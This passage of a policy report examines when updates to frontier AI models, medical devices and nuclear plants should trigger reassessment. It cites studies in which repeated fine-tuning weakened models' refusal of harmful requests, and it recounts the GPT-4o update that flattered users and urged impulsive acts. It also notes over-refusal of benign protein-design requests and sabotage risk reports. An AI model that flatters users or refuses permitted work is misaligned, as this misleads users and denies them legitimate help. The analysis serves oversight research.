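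OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risks have changed. Companies that sign the Code must run such tests at trigger points they set themselves, so OpenAI's wording is less definite than its obligation.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate card.

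Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards were voluntary but were the industry's main tool for being open about safety tests. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important. A month later OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT and published some of its safety results on a new web page. Johannes Heidecke, then the company's head of safety systems, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than OpenAI's o3.

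Heidecke's argument is reasonable for catastrophic abilities. If o3 can't help an amateur build a weapon, a less capable model probably can't either. Anthropic now relies on much the same logic when it compares a new model with the most capable ones it has already analysed. But the argument doesn't cover safeguards, because a less capable model may refuse fewer dangerous requests. The timing was also poor, because OpenAI released o3 and its system card two days after GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 came out, outsiders had no published assessment of o3 to compare it with.

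The bar for "frontier" also rises each time a company releases a stronger model, so the company can then release more capable models below that level without calling them frontier models. SB 53 avoids this problem because it defines the term by training compute.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with the last assessed version

Google DeepMind has also given up its multiple. Under version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026, it carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version needs another one only if it meets both of these conditions:

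1. It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better than the last version that had a full assessment.
2. Google DeepMind believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

The company checks for improvements by comparing model versions after a round of post-training, the further training that follows the main run. It looks at each version's origin, size, types of input and scores on general tests. It may then run quick versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. Versions that get most of their abilities from the same main training run count as the same model, but the company still compares them this way.

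The baseline is a good one because, like the FDA's last cleared device, it stays put while small gains add up.

Both conditions require an improvement in what the model can do, so a version with the same abilities and weaker safeguards doesn't meet them. If an update let through 6% of dangerous requests instead of 2%, the risk would roughly triple, but the model would be no more capable. Google DeepMind may still revise its view of the remaining risk after monitoring the model in use, but by then the new version will already have been released.

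*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, finds the framework easier to understand than its predecessors, including on when the company reassesses a new version of a model. But it also finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability, and doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. This matters especially for updates, because a product team that wants to release soon has an incentive to judge that a gain in performance isn't "material".

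The coding start-up Magic chose a simpler trigger in 2024. It would introduce full tests for dangerous abilities once its models solved more than half the problems in LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming tasks. Outsiders with access to the model could check that score. But the trigger works only once, so a company whose models have passed the mark needs another rule for later changes.

### Carrying results over from one version to the next

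All three large developers let an earlier assessment cover a later model to some extent. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports if it can justify the grouping. OpenAI can skip a six-month update for a model that is similarly safe or safer. Google DeepMind does not carry out a new full assessment until it finds a material gain.

This avoids a lot of work that would reveal little. It's less convincing when a model is close to a threshold, because a small gain might be enough to cross it. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to its log, the company determined that the model couldn't fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, which was the threshold at the time. But it admitted that this capability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

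Anthropic had prepared for the difficulty when it released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, by promising a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. Whether a model is "clearly more capable" is still a judgement, but outsiders can compare the two models because Anthropic chose a public one as the baseline.

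The current triggers compare as follows:

| Developer and duty | Baseline | Measure | Time limit | Decider | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report | Previous Risk Report | None, because the report is due anyway | Every 3 to 6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Public, with the full text for the board, the trust and at least 200 staff |
| Anthropic: analysis of a new public model | All models whose relevant risks it has analysed in public | Significantly more capable | On release | Anthropic | Public |
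| Anthropic: analysis of an internal model | All models whose relevant risks it has analysed in public | Significantly greater risk of sabotage or automated research | 30 days after Anthropic determines this | Anthropic | Public |
| OpenAI: updated Model Report | The case for accepting the model's risks | Whether something has materially undermined that case | None in the framework, but a check every 6 months for the most capable models | OpenAI | EU AI Office, under the Code of Practice |
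| Google DeepMind: new full assessment | Last version that had a full assessment | A gain in capability that could undermine the case for accepting the risks | No number of days | Google DeepMind, with no named officer | Internal, with governments informed only of unmitigated, material risks to public safety |

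## Who decides that a change is small: the nuclear plant rule

AI companies, like device makers and banks, judge for themselves whether a change matters, and almost every rule about changes depends on this kind of self-assessment. Operators of US nuclear plants have screened their own changes for decades under the regulation 10 CFR 50.59. After one of those screenings went badly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its inspector general examined it in unusual detail.

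### From safety report to licence amendment

The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant's equipment and procedures, the accidents the plant must withstand, and the calculations showing that it would. The operator must keep the report up to date.

Suppose an operator wants to replace a cooling pump with a model that starts more slowly. It would go through these steps:

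1. Engineers establish that the new pump is safe and does its job. People who didn't design the change must check the design.
2. The operator checks whether the change conflicts with the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. If it does, the operator needs a licence amendment.
3. In the first screening, the operator considers whether the change affects a function described in the safety report, the way the plant performs that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. An identical pump would count as maintenance, and the process would end here. A slower one probably affects an analysis.
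4. The operator evaluates the change in writing against eight criteria.
5. If the change meets any of the eight, the operator must obtain an amendment, redesign the change or drop it. If it meets none, the operator can install the pump, and it includes a summary of the evaluation in its next periodic report to the NRC.

The eCFR lists the eight criteria, which in plainer words are these:

| | The change would |
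|---|---|
| 1 | make an accident already analysed more than minimally more frequent |
| 2 | make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely |
| 3 | make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse |
| 4 | make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse |
| 5 | make a new type of accident possible |
| 6 | make possible a malfunction with a new kind of result |
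| 7 | exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material |
| 8 | depart from a method of analysis described in the safety report |

The operator must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, which may be decades later. It may discard records of changes to procedures after five years.

The screening also affects the public. When an operator applies for an amendment, the NRC publishes a notice and people can request a hearing. They don't get that opportunity if the operator concludes that it doesn't need an amendment.

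### Why "any increase" became "more than a minimal increase"

Before 1999, an operator needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read literally, that covered almost every change. A new valve, for example, has a slightly different failure rate from the old one, and few engineers could be certain that the rate wasn't higher.

Not all operators read the old criteria literally. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, explains that the commission wrote the current version because operators had applied the old criteria inconsistently. That 1999 revision loosened the test in two ways, because a change now counts only if it "would" increase the risk, and only if the increase is more than minimal. FDA's rule for devices still uses "could".

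The commission set stricter limits on changes to methods of analysis. An operator can alter part of a method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and can switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved it for the intended use. Otherwise an operator could make a risk look smaller by choosing a more favorable calculation.

### What "minimal" means in numbers

The regulation doesn't define "minimal". The definition operators use comes from their own trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, in guidance called NEI 96-07. The NRC endorsed it in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000). Engineers can rely on qualitative judgement, but the guidance has benchmarks for cases in which they calculate a figure:

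| What rises | Largest increase that still counts as minimal |
|---|---|
| Frequency of an accident | 10% |
| Likelihood that a component malfunctions | A doubling |
| Radiation dose from an accident | 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the legal limit, as long as the new dose stays within the NRC's own guideline for that accident |

A doubling counts as minimal only for a single component. If the weaker component made an accident more than 10% more frequent, the operator would still need approval under the first criterion.

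The dose test limits both the size of each increase and the total from successive changes. Suppose, using invented doses, that the legal limit is 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose), the NRC's guideline for that accident is 10 rem and the current calculated dose is 5 rem. Without applying to the NRC, the operator can make a change that raises the dose by a tenth of the 20 rem gap between the current dose and the legal limit, bringing it to 7 rem. The gap is then 18 rem, so the next change can add 1.8 rem. A third increase of a tenth of the gap would bring the dose to 10.4 rem, which exceeds the guideline, so the operator would have to apply first.

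Without that fixed ceiling, the dose could keep rising towards the legal limit. The rule treats the safety report as including every change the operator has made since the report was last updated, so the baseline moves each time the operator approves its own change. FDA's baseline, by contrast, moves only when the agency clears a device.

### San Onofre

A steam generator is a large heat exchanger. Hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water around them. If a tube leaks, radioactive water gets into the clean side.

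Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors at its San Onofre plant, one in January 2010 and the other in January 2011. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the new ones. Edison sought amendments for related changes to its technical specifications, such as the criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes, but concluded under 50.59 that it didn't need approval for the new design itself. NRC inspectors reviewed that evaluation in 2009 and raised no issues.

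On 31 January 2012, a tube in one of the newer generators leaked. The company estimated that the release exposed a member of the public to at most 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit. But more than 100 tubes had worn against each other within a year of operation, and an NRC inspection team reported that eight failed pressure tests. Neither reactor ran again, and in June 2013 the company announced that it would close them permanently.

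The cause was a design error. The designers' computer model had predicted milder steam and water conditions than those that occurred in the generators, and the tubes vibrated into one another.

#### What the investigators found in the screening

*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) gives the NRC staff's account and responds to the inspector general's inquiry of the year before. The company had switched from one structural analysis program to another and treated this as adjusting a method, when it was adopting a different one. It therefore never addressed whether the NRC had approved the new program for that use. Inspectors classed this as a minor violation because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would have needed approval. The inspector general counted at least 14 other changed methods of analysis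 that the company's screening didn't mention.

The inspector general also criticized the NRC, whose inspectors had missed opportunities to spot the weaknesses in 2009. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that the staff documented reviews of only two of the six updates to the plant's safety report over ten years.

The blog *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes* (steamshovel2002, 2014) excerpts the inspector general's interviews at length. The inspector assigned to the steam generator file in 2009 had joined straight from college and was on about his second inspection of this kind. An NRC expert who read the file later found general statements that the company never supported, including one that the new materials were "a vast improvement". The same expert thought inspectors had too few hours to review such a file properly.

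#### Should the company have asked?

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined whether San Onofre had needed a license amendment and whether reviewing one could have revealed the problems. These questions have different answers, though people often merge them.

NRC officials disagreed about whether the company had needed an amendment. According to Dapas and colleagues, the special inspection team determined that the company's conclusion was consistent with the rule, though the inspector general complained that the team had never documented an answer. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office thought the company had needed one. In steamshovel2002's excerpts, he bases this on what the agency knew by 2013 and declines to say what the answer would have been in 2009. An NRC branch chief said he would have rejected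 the paperwork as inadequate, but he couldn't tell from it whether the company had needed an amendment.

The branch chief's answer is probably the fairest. The file didn't justify the company's conclusion, and a better file might or might not have. That uncertainty is a serious failure, because the written evaluation exists so that someone else can check the decision.

#### Would a review have found the fault?

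Dapas and colleagues argue that the screening had no bearing on the leak. Nobody had recognised the design error, so even a flawless screening would have used the same faulty predictions and found no increase in risk.

The criteria about risk depend on the company's own estimate, but the eighth criterion applies when the company changes a method of analysis. The company knows when it has done this, even if it has no idea that the new design is dangerous. A procedural trigger like this can therefore, by luck, send a dangerous change to the regulator when a test based on estimated risk would not.

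We can only guess whether NRC reviewers would then have noticed the error. A former head of the regional office thought they would at least have asked good questions. The design allowed steam to fill up to 95% of the volume in parts of the generator, while no other plant exceeded 90%. But a former director of the NRC's reactor office said that the 50.59 process isn't meant to stop a company from buying bad equipment, and that about 53 plants had replaced steam generators under it without trouble.

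According to the same excerpts, the NRC came to doubt the company's model after the leak, when an NRC researcher ran an independent simulation and got different results. A reviewer who ran one in 2009 might well have found the fault, but one who only read the company's calculations could easily have approved the design. The claim that the NRC would never have approved it is plausible only if its reviewers would have found the fault, which was widely known by 2013.

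### Remedies and what they cost

San Onofre shows the limits of *recorded reasons*, the least burdensome remedy. The company had a long document, but it lacked the evidence to support its conclusions. A useful record would identify the exact change, the part of the baseline it affects and the test results behind each conclusion. Suppose the firm with the urgent-care software makes 26 updates a year, and each takes 4 hours to screen or 40 hours to evaluate fully. Fully evaluating all 26 would take 1,040 hours, about half of one employee's year. Screening all 26 and fully evaluating only the five that need it would take 304 hours.

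In *sampling inspections*, the regulator reads some of these files. If an inspector picks five of the firm's 26 updates at random, a wrongly screened update has a 19% chance of being picked. If inspectors recognise half of the errors they read, the chance of finding that error is about 10%. Picking the biggest changes improves the odds, but San Onofre's inspectors picked the right file and still missed the problem. After the leak, the NRC chose to train its inspectors better rather than give them more hours, because extra hours would have required a bigger budget or taken time from other inspections. It also planned to flag major modifications that experts might need to review before a plant restarts.

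*Penalties for failing to ask* depend on the odds of discovery. Suppose notifying the regulator would delay a release and cost the urgent-care firm $200,000. With a 10% chance of discovery, a fine would have to exceed about $2 million before a purely self-interested firm preferred to notify. Fines that large are hard to justify when specialists can disagree in good faith about whether notice was required, and they would encourage firms to report every change. It would be fairer to reserve heavy penalties for missing or misleading reasons, and to impose them whether or not the change did any harm.

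A rule that *doubtful cases must be notified* already applies to European banks, which have to choose the highest tier that might fit. It removes the excuse that the standard was vague. If the urgent-care firm considers one update a year clearly significant and is unsure about five more, its notifications rise from one to six. The weakness is that the firm must admit to being unsure, and a firm in a hurry will tend to feel certain. (An engineer's written doubts in the file would help a regulator here, which is a reason to protect engineers who record them.)

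*Outside review of screenings* brings in someone who loses nothing if a change is delayed. It is slow and expensive for a firm with updates every two weeks, and a reviewer the firm pays may want to be hired again. Independent reviewers can also be wrong, since the NRC's own specialists disagreed widely over one file. The review is probably worth the time and money for the few changes that come close to the threshold.

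The former regional head suggested a blunter rule that would take some changes out of self-screening altogether. Replacing a major component of the reactor's cooling system would always need an amendment. For steam generators, that would have meant fifty-odd reviews to examine one bad design, and the reviewers might still have missed it. But operators rarely make such replacements and plan them years ahead, so a wait does less damage than it would to a software repair. For the urgent-care firm, the equivalent would be a short list of changes that it must always report, starting with a new underlying language model.

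Critics also suspected that the company had designed the generators to fit under 50.59 and avoid scrutiny, but the NRC rejected this as a concern. Dapas and colleagues see no safety problem in designing a change to stay below the threshold, and NEI 96-07 expressly allows it. Allowing this makes sense if the threshold measures risk well, because the operator then has a reason to choose a safer design. Otherwise, the operator may only learn what to leave out of the analysis.

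### The 2026 proposal

The NRC's proposed rule would change 50.59 in two ways, as part of a much larger overhaul that President Trump ordered in May 2025.

Operators could choose to show that an increase is minimal by using probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the failure rates of a plant's components to estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged and how often a large early release of radioactive material would follow. The NRC must have accepted the operator's model in an earlier application, and the change must preserve safety margins and layers of backup. This option would apply only to the first two criteria, on the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. One of the San Onofre inspectors had wanted the rule to give a specific value for "minimal", and calculated results would at least make two operators' answers easier to compare. But they wouldn't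 reveal an error like San Onofre's, because the calculation would show almost no extra risk if it was based on the assumption that the tubes were sound.

The other change, to the eighth criterion, would let an operator adopt new methods of analysis without approval if the NRC had approved its programme for testing them, including how it checks a computer model against reality and estimates the uncertainty. FDA's plans for changes agreed in advance work similarly.

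This would relax the one criterion that might have sent San Onofre's design to the NRC, but it could address the failure there more directly, since the designers had trusted a flow model that was wrong. Its effect would depend largely on which models are covered. The programmes would be voluntary, and the NRC would let each operator choose which models to include, although a method outside the programme would still be subject to the existing test.

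Some new types of reactor may already use a different test. In June 2026, the NRC endorsed an industry method as an alternative to the 50.59 criteria for plants whose licences rely more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment (Federal Register, 2026).

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 31 August. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides from a public meeting that month, gives December 2026 as the estimated date for the final version. In July, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, had told reporters that the commission might not review the final version until early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

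## How small changes have added up to large ones

The new steam generators at San Onofre were one large change. A product can also become dangerous through a series of changes that each seem too small to report.

Small changes can add up to large ones in three ways. They can accumulate along one dimension, as when every update makes a model refuse slightly fewer dangerous requests. They can interact, so that changes that are harmless alone become harmful together. The baseline can also move, because someone compares each version only with the one before it. The evidence is stronger for some of these than others, and a notification threshold wouldn't have caught all of them.

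### Fine-tuning the same model again and again

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested directly whether small changes add up. They fine-tuned three openly available models, each three times in a row, on harmless material: computer code, German summaries and science questions. Each round used 5,000 examples, and they tried all six orders of the three subjects. They then put 240 harmful requests to the model, and another model judged whether it had complied.

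| Model | Harmful requests obeyed at the start | After three rounds (average of six orders) | Range across orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6% to 52.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9% to 76.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8% to 15.4% |

Every sequence ended worse than it began, although not every round made things worse. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 72.9% to 57.9% in the last round. The order also mattered a lot. Llama's rate rose to only 10.4% when training on science questions came first, but it ended at 47.7% on average when that training came last. A firm therefore can't measure an update's effect once and assume that the same update will have the same effect later.

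Suppose a firm had to report any rise of 15 percentage points. In four of Llama's six orders, the first round added about 23 to 25 points, so the firm would have had to report whether it compared each version with the previous one or with the original. In the other two orders, which began with science questions, Llama's rate went from 5.8% to 10.4% and then 22.1%, before ending at 19.6% or 27.9%, depending on the order. No single round added more than 11.7 points, so the firm would never have had to report if it compared each version with the previous one. If it used the original for comparison, it would have had to report after the second round, when the total rise reached 16.3 points.

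The firm might have had no reason to suspect a problem. After fine-tuning, Llama's score on the coding task rose from about 7 to 53 points. Its refusal rate on harmless requests that looked dangerous fell from 72.4% to an average of 12.3%, which looks like an improvement to a product team.

Measuring how much the model's internals had changed wouldn't have helped either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the pattern of activity inside Mistral linked to refusing. Ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with examples of safe answers mixed in shifted this pattern by about the same amount, but models obeyed 69.6% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.0% when the safe examples were included.

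The drift is also avoidable. Mixing safe answers into the fine-tuning data made Mistral refuse 66.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 13.0%. A gentler method, which trained the model to keep matching its original outputs on 500 stored examples, kept its behavior close to the original. Llama obeyed 4.9% of harmful requests after this training. These are small models, and the ordinary fine-tuning included no safety examples, so the results probably apply more to firms that adapt an open model than to the largest developers updating their own.

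A large decline in safety can follow a series of small ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) followed models through a single round of fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B's safety score fell gradually at first and then collapsed, and Llama-2-7B behaved similarly. Llama-3.1-8B's score declined more evenly on one of two datasets.

Some AI agents also change themselves by storing and reusing what they learn from earlier tasks. In stress tests, *SEABench* (2026) recorded 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by such agents (32%), compared with 833 in the same number of attempts by agents that hadn't changed themselves (24%). The agents that had changed also completed more tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%). *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) ran agents for up to 800 steps and found that safety declined even when they learned only from harmless experience. A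 rule requiring a firm to screen each change is poorly suited to these agents, because nobody at the firm decides on the individual changes.

### New releases tend to jump

Comparisons of successive releases give less support for steady drift. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found little change between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on prompts about demographic groups. Harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%, and the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 6.62% to 8.61%.

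Where studies do find a large difference, it often appears all at once. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave protein-design requests to 19 models, including three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were indistinguishable. Version 4.7 then refused 76.6% of the benign requests, up from 32.9%, without getting better at detecting requests that could help someone make a weapon. Weidener and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's refusals come largely from the service around the model rather than from its weights, so a reporting trigger based on training might have missed this jump.

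*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) describes another jump, in Alibaba's Qwen models. Attaching an image to a harmless request made the newest of three versions refuse 28 percentage points more often, compared with 8 points for an earlier one. But the earlier version already refused 72% of these requests without an image, so its refusal rate had less room to rise.

Safety can also improve from one release to the next, or move in different directions at different companies:

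- *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro released between March and June 2025. The rate at which the model tried to persuade people of harmful things fluctuated, then fell by about 50 points in some of the worst categories.
- *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. Mistral's Pixtral models refused slightly less often, and one newer Qwen model slightly more.
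- *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) cites one study that found large differences in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and another that found GPT-3.5's answers on 18 decision biases largely consistent across versions.

These studies each cover only a few versions and provide little evidence about the many smaller updates in between. Still, a large change between two releases is easy to catch if the firm runs the right test, since even a comparison with the previous version would reveal it.

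### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had not run the right test to catch this. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI published a longer account that blamed the combined effect of several changes meant to help the model make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal (a score that steers the model during training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

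Each change had looked beneficial alone. Learning from a thumbs-down seems sensible because it usually means something was wrong with an answer, but people sometimes reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse.

An invented example shows how separate tests of each change could miss their combined effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 10 points higher than a flattering one. Adding user ratings shifts the score 6 points towards the flattering answer, and two other changes shift it 3 points each. The honest answer still scores higher with any one of these changes, but with all three the flattering answer scores 2 points higher.

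OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, and most results were good:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

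OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the launch process did not cover it. The update's numbers were good, though a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI took two days of monitoring to see that the model was misbehaving. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took around 24 hours.

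The case does not show conclusively that the changes interacted. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment in which the company removed one change at a time. The new feedback signal might have caused most of the damage by itself, which would also fit the first account.

A notification threshold would probably have missed the update. The extra training was unlikely to have come near a compute threshold, and the model hadn't gained a dangerous capability. Requiring OpenAI to assess the changes together wouldn't have helped much, because it already did. A rule that made new reward signals reportable would have produced a notice, but the regulator would have received the same encouraging test results that OpenAI had. The regulator might have learned something useful if the notice had to include the testers' doubts.

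OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. In this case, watching the model after release and being able to reverse the update quickly helped more than a notice would have. A waiting period with no exception for repairs would have delayed Sunday night's fix.

### A better risk score and a worse alarm

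Changes can also interact across products from different companies. In the CERRE paper's hypothetical hospital, four AI systems from four vendors form a chain:

1. A risk score estimates, before an operation, how likely a patient is to die or suffer major complications.
2. An adviser in the operating room suggests doses of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients who have a high score.
3. An alarm on the ward monitors patients afterwards. It reacts to smaller changes in a patient's vital signs if the score put that patient in a high-risk class.
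4. A planning tool uses the alarm's estimates to help allocate beds and decide on discharges.

The vendor of the risk score recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A change control plan covers the update, so the vendor probably doesn't need a new assessment. But the makers of the anaesthesia adviser and the ward alarm validated their products with the old scores.

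As an invented example, suppose the high-risk class starts at a score of 10%. An 82-year-old patient scores 12% under the old version, which exaggerated the risk for people of that age, and 9% under the new one. The new score is a better estimate, but it puts the patient in the low-risk class, where the alarm alerts a nurse only after a larger change.

None of the usual triggers applies. The score's vendor had planned its change, and the alarm's maker hasn't changed anything. Even if the vendor had to report every update, a regulator that looked only at the score would see an improvement. The problem would show up only if someone tested the score and the alarm together, or measured how well the alarm was working on the ward.

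CERRE uses the case to ask how responsibility should be divided, and doesn't suggest that the case has happened. The case shows a gap in the rules, but it isn't evidence of how often that gap harms patients.

### The ancestors of a hip implant

In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, through its 510(k) process without a clinical study. By 2010, a registry in England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the implant worldwide that year.

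In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced this clearance from the ASR XL back through its predicates, their predicates, and so on. They found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 52 versions of the socket and 15 femoral heads and sleeves.

The chain ended with three metal hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had stopped making all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

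Interaction between design features may also have contributed to the ASR XL's high failure rate. The device resembled earlier ones in its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its femoral head, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". They think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since an Australian registry could detect it after nine months.

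Even the lowest notification threshold couldn't have helped here, because DePuy did notify the FDA. The failure came afterwards, when the agency asked whether the implant was similar enough to earlier ones. Comparing it with the original hips in the chain wouldn't have been a good test either, because those were bad. A fixed baseline is useful only if somebody has shown that it is safe.

The study covers one device, chosen because it had failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often long chains lead to harm. Many other devices have long chains. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes and found that they had a median of 33 earlier devices in their ancestry, spread over seven generations on average. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, found 50 devices in the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da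 Vinci Si, including forceps, laparoscopes and a positioning system. "Predicate creep" is their term for the gradual change that such chains allow.

Software can move further from its original use than hip implants can. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test, cleared in 2008, that identifies where in the body a tumour began. Its predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune diseases, whose own predicate was a system for detecting illegal drugs. All three used a program to compare a sample with a database.

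### AI devices and recalls

AI devices have similar chains. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) studied devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended from a device without AI, and in radiology the AI's task often changed along the chain. The researchers considered this a safety concern, but they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI.

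More recent AI devices mostly have AI predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 141 different main predicates for the devices cleared in 2024, and 91 of those predicates used AI. Half of the predicates had been on the market for 2.2 years or less. At that pace, a chain could take four or five steps in a decade.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covers 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44.1%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices that relied on such a predicate had 6.4 times matched devices' risk of a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). The study would not have counted DePuy's recall, which the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall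 DEPUY ASR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) puts in the less serious Class II.

*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* has a much larger sample and counts both classes. Of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, manufacturers recalled 11.4%. The recall rate was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8), but fewer than 1% of devices had such predicates.

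More directly relevant to moving baselines, the same study found that the recall rate was 0.78 points lower for each increase of one standard deviation in the age of a device's newest predicate. The difference is small, and it may only mean that makers of fast-changing products use newer predicates and also have more recalls.

Neither study measured how much a device differed from the first device in its chain. Their results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that some types of product are dangerous and so are the later devices based on them. Recall rates are also a crude measure of how well a regulator reviews devices. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that devices with full premarket approval had 2.74 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices, probably because the FDA reserves full approval for the riskiest products.

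In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%) by August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers were much less certain that the lack of a study itself raised the risk.

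## Rules for counting small changes together

A regulator has five basic ways to catch a series of changes that are individually too small to report, though none catches every kind of gradual change. It can require a firm to compare every release with the last assessed version, to add up its changes over a set period, or to count the parts of a divided change as one. It can also have the product reassessed on fixed dates, or limit in advance how much the product may change in total.

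### The five rules and one example

Let x(0) be a measure of the last fully assessed version, such as its score for a dangerous ability, and let x(n) be the same measure after release n. Release n multiplies the measure by r(n) = x(n) ÷ x(n − 1). The threshold, T, is a fourfold rise, the figure Anthropic's policy used until 2026.

| Rule | The firm must report or reassess when |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | x(n) ÷ x(0) is at least T |
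| Time window | the ratios from the past W months, multiplied together, come to at least T |
| Splitting ban | the ratios that belong to one project, multiplied together, come to at least T |
| Calendar | P months have passed since the last assessment |
| Movement cap | all the changes since the regulator set the cap, multiplied together, would exceed B, with a fall counting as much as the rise that would undo it |

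For a measure in percentage points, such as the share of urgent cases that software misses, the firm would add differences instead of multiplying ratios.

Suppose the threshold and the cap, B, are both fourfold, and the window and the calendar are both set at 12 months. A developer releases a new version every two months, and each version scores 1.5 times as high as the one before. No single release comes near the threshold, but the scores rise to 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 and then 5.06 times the level at the last assessment, passing the threshold at the fourth release.

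In a second version of the example, the fourth release undoes the third, and a fifth raises the score again. The total after each release is 1.5, 2.25, 3.38, 2.25 and 3.38. A third version again has four releases, but each raises a different measure by a factor of 1.5.

| Rule | Four rises | Five releases, with a reversal | Four different measures |
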